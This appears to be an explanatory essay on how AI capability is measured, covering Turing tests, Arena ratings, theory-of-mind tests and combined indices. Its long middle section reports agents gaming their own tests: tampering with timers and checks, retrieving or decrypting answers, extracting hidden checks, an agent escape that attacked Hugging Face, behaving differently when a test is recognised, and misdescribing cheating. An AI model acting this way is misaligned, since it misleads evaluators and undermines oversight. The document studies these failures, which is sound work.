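GPT-4o's result is a good reason not to treat the Turing test as a measure of general ability. Judges found GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally human, although only GPT-4o could write working programs and explain a chemistry problem. ELIZA succeeded partly because some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI. A model that answers like a polished assistant fails because it sounds like a machine, however capable it is.

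The persona raises the question of whose ability the test measured. Temtsin and colleagues noted that the persona in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, a young person who used slang and didn't take the game seriously, closely resembled Eugene Goostman. The comparison is partly right, since a bored teenager can get away with short replies. But Eugene's persona excused the program for not knowing things, whereas GPT-4.5's mostly kept it from showing how much it knew. An instruction to act like an introvert would not have made ELIZA a good conversationalist.

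The researchers did supply the idea of what a convincing human would sound like. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models perhaps lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Segersven and Henttonen's experiment weakens this objection for newer models. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and let it write its own instructions. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the person's, which removed length as a possible clue.

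Imitating a harder target well does seem to require ability. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) had language models imitate one another and ranked them by how well they did. The ranking broadly matched established leaderboards, although the game used no test questions. Passing as a person in a short text chat is therefore a real competence, and models have shown it in two languages and with several groups of judges. But it is a narrow one, so finding out whether a model can do accounts or diagnose a fault requires testing it on those tasks.

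### How votes become a ranking

Chat leaderboards ask people a different question, which of two answers they prefer. The most influential, Chatbot Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before learning their names. A statistical method then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If model A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of votes for A, leaving out ties, is

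1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

A model is expected to win 50 per cent of its comparisons against a model with the same rating, and 64 per cent against one rated 100 points lower. The method can compare two models that have never been paired directly by using their results against shared opponents.

Visitors keep bringing new questions, so a developer can't rely on memorised answers. But voters often don't know whether an answer is right, since many ask about things they don't know. In August 2024 the operators estimated how much style influenced the votes by adding differences in length and in the use of headings, bold type and lists to the ranking formula. They then ranked the models with those effects removed. Length had the largest effect. Some small models with long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

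This correction can go too far, because an answer may be longer because it explains more. Ware and Williams had the same problem with their lively lecturer, who got better ratings but whose students also did better on the test. Style affects expert readers too. Armstrong had 32 management professors rate the competence of research from its concluding paragraphs, including versions he had made easier to read without changing the content. The easier versions averaged 3.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for the originals. Making two of the passages harder to read than the originals lowered their ratings slightly, so the professors seem to have marked down plain writing without rewarding obscurity.

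### Llama 4 and the best of many variants

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. When they tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, so the votes for the chat version, though genuine, were a poor guide to the model developers could download.

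Later that month Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of how companies used Arena. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the months before the release. A company could test several versions under false names and make public only the one that scored highest. Singh and colleagues argued that this practice favoured a few large companies and would raise scores even if the variants were equally good.

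To estimate how much luck can matter, suppose a company submits 20 variants of equal quality, and each receives 1,200 votes against opponents of the same quality.

1. Each variant should win about 600 votes. Chance alone gives a standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, of √(1,200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17.3 votes.
2. The highest of 20 random results lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the middle.
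3. The best variant should therefore win about 632 votes, or 52.7 per cent.
4. According to the rating formula, 52.7 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 19 points.

A rival that submitted one equally good model would on average gain nothing from luck. With four times as many votes per variant, the lucky lead would shrink to about 9 points. If the company released the winner and the operators added 12,000 new votes to the first 1,200, the lead would fall below 2 points. Luck therefore matters most when a company announces a score on release day. Real variants also differ in how well they please voters, so choosing the best of 27 captures some real improvement as well as luck.

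Arena's operators replied that their rules on testing before release had been public for more than a year and were open to every developer. They said that trying several versions to see which one people like is a normal way to improve a product, and they disputed some of the study's figures, including the share of open models on the site. These are fair points about whether Arena broke its own rules, but they don't remove the advantage in the calculation, which depends only on how many versions a company tests and whether it reveals all of them.

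Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The operators objected that a program, not human voters, had judged that test. The result shows that companies with more Arena data could prepare for Arena's style of question, but not how many places they gained on the Arena leaderboard.

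### Can models tell what people believe?

Experts have also disagreed about how to interpret answers that everyone can read. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want or believe, and psychologists test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. A child who says Sam expects chocolate has separated Sam's belief from the truth.

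In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Within weeks Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, slightly altered the stories. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label.

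Ullman's alterations should have changed the answer, so GPT-3.5's failures on them are good evidence that it was relying on the story's familiar pattern. He argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because an average can't show how a model gets its answers.

Kosinski published a much stricter version of his test in 2024. It had 40 tasks with eight scenarios each, including some in which the character could see inside the container or had been told what it held. A model passed a task only if it answered all 16 questions about the scenarios correctly. GPT-3.5 now solved 20 per cent of the tasks, which supports Ullman's criticism of the original claim. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-olds. A model that always gave the standard false-belief answer would have scored zero, so Ullman's explanation can't account for GPT-4's result.

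Later researchers tested whether models use what they infer. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, gave models stories such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has mould inside. GPT-4o correctly said that the shopper didn't know about the mould, and it got more than 95 per cent of such questions right. When asked what the person would do next, such as pay for the crisps or report them, it was right only about half the time. GPT-4o has since been replaced, and its scores don't show what newer models can do, but the two kinds of question still test different things.

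In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues called these abilities literal theory of mind, which means predicting what someone else will think or do, and functional theory of mind, which means adapting one's behaviour to that prediction. A model could do well on the popcorn story and still lack functional theory of mind if, when planning a surprise party, it copied the guest of honour into the invitation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, still treats the gap between literal and functional theory of mind as a separate topic, and also discusses how people and machines might reach similar behaviour by different routes. The argument has therefore moved on from whether models can answer false-belief questions.

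### Models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many tests use a language model to grade the answers. Model judges have some of the same weaknesses as human judges, including a bias toward long answers. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a program giving the same answer to every question could reach the top of a popular chat benchmark graded by a model. That benchmark already corrected for length, so removing one known bias had not made the judge reliable.

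Since then, some test designers have given the judge less freedom and checked its marks against people's. For HealthBench, a medical test from 2025, OpenAI had doctors write a checklist for each conversation, so the grading model checks whether an answer meets specific criteria instead of giving an overall impression. OpenAI also compared the model's marks with doctors'. Other tests, such as LiveBench, avoid the need for a judge by asking questions with definite answers that an ordinary program can check.

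Turing tests are another way to examine model judges, because the right answer is known. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and people evaluate answers from both humans and models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment into a fixed test for model judges, which see only the transcripts and can't ask questions.

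## Agents that game their own tests (2025–2026)

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, edit files and often search the web. It keeps working until it decides that the task is finished. Suppose a test asks for a program that sorts a million names in under a second, and a scoring program checks the result. A chatbot can only respond by writing the code. An agent on the same computer as the scoring program could instead alter the checks, find a file that already holds the sorted list, or copy somebody else's program from the web. It would then get full marks without showing whether it can write a sorting program.

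Researchers call this test gaming or reward hacking. The agent exploits the scoring or the environment in which the test runs, whereas BERT's shortcuts relied on patterns in the test questions.

NIST, the US standards institute, argued in late 2025 that when measuring a model's ability, the evaluator's intent matters regardless of what the model understood. If an agent is asked to fix a program and finds the finished fix online, its score no longer measures how well it fixes programs, even if nobody forbade searching. Whether the model knowingly broke a rule is a separate question that matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it with real work. NIST added that gaming makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that doesn't.

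### How training can reinforce gaming

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring methods more likely. An exploit the program doesn't detect gets the same reward as honest work.

A simplified calculation shows how fast an exploit can spread during training. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 4 per cent of its attempts and it always works, while honest attempts succeed one time in five. Out of 100 attempts, about 4 successes come from the exploit and 19 from honest work. If each new round of attempts copies the mix of successes from the round before, the exploit's share rises to 17 per cent, then 51 per cent, then 84 per cent. If honest attempts succeeded four times in five, the exploit's share would reach only about 8 per cent after three rounds. The calculation ignores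 the fact that real training also improves the honest method, but gaming should still spread fastest on tasks that the model finds hard.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites some direct evidence that models game their tests. It is a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In one study it cites, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, looked at what the model o3 did when people's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. As training went on, o3 increasingly did what the grader rewarded. In another study, by Kunvar Thaman, some models that didn't game standard tasks did game harder versions of them.

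### Asking a model not to cheat

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models on long software and research tasks. In June 2025, its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described cases of reward hacking by several developers' models, most of them by o3. In one task, o3 had to speed up a calculation. Its program found and returned the correct result that the scoring program had already computed, and tampered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time.

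On HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks, o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs. On another, RE-Bench, it did so in about 30 per cent, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it eventually did so in every run. RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring program, and METR suspected that this both made the program easier to exploit and gave the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

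METR then added various sentences to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Rogero reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Sentence added | Runs in which o3 planned to game the test |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

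Differences of two or three runs could easily be chance, so the table gives no good reason to think that any sentence helped.

Ignorance of the user's intention doesn't explain all of this. METR showed o3 its own plan for the speed task and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores. It knew of only one person who had gamed a task in a similar way, but people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR had occasionally caught them doing that.

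In one group of runs, the agent wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted these runs as gaming because the agent might have learned the habit in training. By NIST's standard, the runs didn't harm the measurement, since looking for a missing file can't raise a score.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Reviewers can disagree about whether an unusual solution is cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that cannot be passed honestly. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes their automated checks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a check requires the function to reject 7. A program that follows the instructions fails, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

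The researchers told the models to put the instructions first, to leave the checks alone, and to stop and explain if a check was wrong. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected result, and 54 per cent of those with two contradictory checks. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result, each of which involves a single file. Some models edited the checks, and others wrote programs that gave special answers for the exact test cases.

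Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% |
| Several attempts, with feedback on failures | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
| Hiding the checks from the model | Fell almost to zero |

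Hiding the checks also made models do worse on the original, solvable tasks. The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

The success of stricter instructions seems to conflict with METR's table. One likely reason is that METR only told o3 what to avoid, whereas the strictest wording in ImpossibleBench gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and report the faulty check. The tasks also differed, and the wording mattered much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of the contradictory tasks with looser instructions and 54 per cent with strict ones.

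These figures don't show how often models cheat when an honest solution exists, and the rate on ordinary tasks could be far lower. But real benchmarks contain impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench, and a pass on one of those is just as suspect.

### Finding the answers

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its makers encrypted the answers so that a search wouldn't turn them up. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes recognised the test and decrypted its answers. After many failed searches, the model concluded that its question probably came from a benchmark and went through the known ones to find out which. According to The Decoder, the model ruled out one benchmark after checking 122 of its questions. Once it had identified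 BrowseComp, it found the encrypted answers online and wrote a program to decrypt them.

Rogero counts two successful and sixteen failed attempts of this kind. One run used about 40.5 million tokens, the pieces of words a model reads and writes. That was 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026).

The leaks barely changed Claude's score. In the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic says it flagged 11 answers that several copies of Claude, working together, had reached by unintended routes. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, Claude got 8 of the 11 right by searching, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The episode is more worrying for people who design tests, because many of them had relied on encryption to keep published answers out of reach.

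On SWE-bench and its successors, agents can find answers with much less effort because the official fixes are public. In June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how often agents did this. Jain works for Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool with its own model, Composer, and promotes its own benchmark built from private code. Cursor therefore benefits if buyers stop trusting public tests.

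A second model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. It judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Claude had usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's history, which came with the test. Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Scores fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7 to 54.0 for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The study is harder to dismiss as marketing because Cursor's model lost the most.

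The 63 per cent figure sounds worse than the drop in the score because Opus 4.8 could pass most of those tasks without retrieving a repair. A score of 87.1 per cent is about 637 passes, of which some 400 used a retrieved repair. With access blocked, the model still passed about 534 tasks, 103 fewer. Even if all the lost passes came from those 400, it passed roughly three-quarters of them without looking up the answer. The remaining score could still be too high, because the model may have remembered some repairs from its training data. It could also be too low, because the block cut off documentation that an honest programmer would consult.

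### Twenty-two models on a security test

The security company Dreadnode used its own commercial software to run a broader comparison. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a test in which an agent has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. Solutions to these tasks were already on the web. A language model read the record of every run, a program searched for signs of cheating that the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

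When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average. Kouremetis and colleagues then removed every pass in which the model had searched for a published solution or looked for the answer in the test's files, which left 26.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without doing either. Nobody had told the models that they couldn't search the web, so "cheating" here means departing from the evaluators' intent, as it does for NIST.

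Other testers have found much less. An earlier NIST check found cheating in about 0.3 per cent of Cybench records. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran five models 475 times each on its own security tests and found rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent. Dreadnode's 33 per cent includes failed attempts, and it comes from runs without the warnings that other testers may include. When Kouremetis and colleagues added warnings, cheating fell and honest passes rose:

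| | No warning | Told not to cheat | Told that cheating means failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Clean passes, Claude Opus 4.8 (of 23) | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Clean passes, Claude Sonnet 5 (of 23) | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean passes, GPT-5.4 (of 23) | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these changes are due to chance. But Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean passes to 20 is too large to be chance. It could evidently have solved many of the tasks it cheated on, unless the warning made it cheat in ways the audit missed. It had fewer clean passes than Opus 4.6 without a warning, when Opus 4.6 had 15, but more than any other model with the plain warning. Subtracting cheated passes corrects an inflated score but can leave it much too low as a measure of what the model can do.

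### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced the same difficulty in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which its researchers had introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that typically take skilled people two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

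METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer, and reading off where it crosses 50 per cent. A made-up example with ten runs at each length shows how much gamed runs can matter:

| Time an expert needs | Honest successes | Gamed runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |

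1. If gamed runs count as failures, the success rate is 70 per cent at 4 hours and 30 per cent at 16. It crosses 50 per cent halfway between them on a scale where each step multiplies the time, which is 8 hours.
2. If the evaluator drops the gamed runs, the rates are 78 per cent (7 of 9) and 60 per cent (3 of 5). The line hasn't reached 50 per cent by the longest task, and extending it gives about 35 hours.
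3. If gamed runs count as successes, the rate is 80 per cent at both lengths. The line is flat there and never reaches 50 per cent, so there is no estimate at all.

The model behaves the same way in all three cases. The estimates differ so much because the gamed runs are concentrated among the longest tasks, where the curve has the least data.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, the software and instructions through which a model takes a test. In some runs the model used early submissions to reveal hidden checks, and in one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

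| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Dropping the gamed runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that there are more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. Even under the usual rule, the interval's upper bound was eight times its lower bound. The result also depended on METR detecting the cheating.

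The usual rule is still the most defensible of the three for measuring what a model has shown it can do, because it gives no credit for work the model didn't do. But it treats every gamed task as one the model would have failed, and Dreadnode's results for Opus 4.8 show how wrong that can be. If METR found all the gaming, 11.3 hours is best read as a low estimate. Dropping the gamed runs would be fair only if the model gamed easy and hard tasks alike. Models seem to game hard tasks more, so the remaining runs are probably too easy and 71 hours is probably too high.

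METR nevertheless concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That evidence is a reasonable fallback, though the model might have gamed some of those benchmarks too. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The full title of METR's November results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "harder to measure", which suggests that measurement has remained difficult since.

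### Models that recognise a test

Claude searched for the BrowseComp answers only after concluding that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition of a test "evaluation awareness." It can make test results unreliable even when there are no answers to find, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that this has begun to happen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) put two Claude models into an environment with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per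 cent.

The writer did the work in a couple of days, tested one added sentence in one artificial environment, and calls the work very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that conduct mattered more than the score, in which case Fable 5.2 was following an implied instruction. Either way, a tester who announces the purpose of such a test could measure a much lower rate of gaming than one who doesn't.

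Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside its models. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the choices changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

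This makes low rates of gaming hard to interpret. On 1 December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published tests of how often agents exploit flaws in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI may well have trained most of the gaming out of its model. But METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. We can't tell which has happened from a test that the model can recognise.

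### How evaluators caught it

Scores alone rarely revealed gaming, except when they were impossibly high. Most of the evidence came from reading transcripts, the records of everything an agent wrote and did. There are too many transcripts for people to read, so evaluators have other models read them first, and those models miss some of the cheating. In one set of runs, METR found three cases by inspecting unusually high scores and four by using a model reader. Only two cases were found both ways, so each method missed at least one of the five. In ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, model readers caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Dreadnode's model reader tended to overlook cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

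Asking the model is even less reliable. Constantin reports that when the AI Security Institute asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Evaluators can use two methods that don't require them to recognise cheating. The first is to set an impossible task, which exposes a model's tendency to cheat but can't show which passes on the real test were honest. The second is to remove access to the answers, which protects the score. Jain's comparison shows how much difference this can make, but evaluators can block only the routes they know about. Rogero notes that when Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried others.

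Sometimes a model's cheating shows in its finished work but not in its explanation. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 rarely seemed to cheat, and when a grading model flagged a few runs, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader because Claude's explanations sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from the ones Claude said it had used, and the differences materially changed what the code did.

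### What an exploit shows about ability

Gaming a test can take real skill, though often not the skill that the test measures, as when Clever Hans read people instead of doing arithmetic. To get the BrowseComp answers, Claude had to form a hypothesis about its situation, test it against many benchmarks and write working code. That is good evidence that it could program and persist, but no evidence that it could find the obscure fact needed to answer the question.

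Security tests blur this distinction because they measure the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. An agent that breaks into a well-defended scoring system has shown some of the ability being tested, even though its score is worthless, whereas one that downloads a published solution has shown only that it can search the web. METR also suggested that models might treat such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and human contestants might sometimes see them the same way.

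Evaluators can keep this information by recording the exploit separately from the score, as evidence about a different ability. They can't infer how capable a model is from how much it games tests, because the studies' results conflict. Jain found much more gaming in newer Claude models than in older ones, but no similar increase among GPT models. In ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero also cites SpecBench, a test of long coding tasks, on which the more capable models gamed less.

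## Testing claims of general capability in today's models (2025–2026)

By early 2026 language models were passing so many kinds of test that some academics thought the models had reached human-level general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued this in *Nature* that February. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran Turing tests there.) They used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and rejected stricter ones. They argued that a machine can be generally intelligent even if it makes mistakes and is ignorant of most subjects, because the same is true of people. They also argued that it doesn't have to think the way people do.

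Their evidence included GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models' help with research and programming. They argued that general intelligence best explains such a wide range of successes, and that we credit other people with it on the same kind of evidence.

Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replied that approximating human answers statistically is different from being intelligent, and that high scores don't show how a system will cope with unfamiliar situations. Testers can investigate how systems handle unfamiliar situations, but the objection about statistics doesn't settle much, because knowing how a program produces its answers doesn't reveal how far its abilities extend.

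Part of the disagreement is about which standard to use. The business professor Ethan Mollick asks whether a model matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, a standard that leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the qualifier because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects.

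### How much ten passes prove

Chen and colleagues rely on the number and variety of tests that models pass, so their argument depends on how much evidence each extra pass adds. Suppose, for illustration, that before any testing there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is broadly competent. A competent model passes a given test 90 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one passes 30 per cent of the time through shortcuts, leaks or luck. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real model.

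1. A 20 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.
2. A competent model is three times as likely to pass (0.9 ÷ 0.3), so each independent pass multiplies the odds by 3.
3. One pass raises the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 per cent.
4. Ten independent passes raise them to 0.25 × 3^10, or about 14,800 to 1, which is a probability of 99.99 per cent.

Now suppose the ten tests share one leak, so a model passes all of them or none. The last nine passes then add no evidence, and the probability stays at 43 per cent. Clever Hans's successes in arithmetic, spelling and music were like this because he used the same cue for all three.

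Testers seldom know whether their tests share a flaw, and even a slight suspicion matters:

| Chance that all ten tests share one flaw | Probability of competence after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 100% | 43% |

An incompetent model would almost never pass ten independent tests, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the tests share a flaw. An eleventh test with the same flaw would not reduce that doubt. A test that is harder to fake helps much more. If only 1 per cent of incompetent models could pass it, a single pass would raise the probability that a model is competent from 20 to 96 per cent, slightly higher than four ordinary passes would raise it.

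No single leak could have produced all the evidence in the *Nature* comment. Leaked answers can raise an exam score, but they don't help a model pass as human in small talk. But the tests share a bias. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also need easily graded tasks for reinforcement learning, so models have practised most on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Their skill at that work may be real, but the work is a poor sample of everything people do, and more benchmarks of the same kind won't improve the sample.

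### What a combined score leaves out

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known combined score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* that describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model's expected score is

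1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A program finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the published scores. Like Arena's ratings, the index can compare two models that have never taken the same test. A single faulty benchmark also distorts the index less than it would a comparison based on that benchmark alone.

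But the method gives every model one number from the start, so it cannot show whether a model's ability is broad. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A company choosing a programming assistant by the overall score would have picked the model with the weaker software results.

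Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Kearns found that the common factor researchers extract from these scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Similarly, shoe size predicts both reading and arithmetic scores in a primary school, because older children have bigger feet and do better at both subjects. Larger models may really be better at most things, but the correlation is weak evidence that one underlying ability produces all the scores. Kearns's method, which treats size and capability separately, predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling alone.

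Scales like these are better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

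The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical skilled people.

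### One model, two scores on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether a model can handle things nobody prepared it for. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test launched in 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

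ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model chooses which written notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
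| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores come from different reasoning settings, each the best for its harness. With the reasoning setting held constant, the adapter added at least 36 points.

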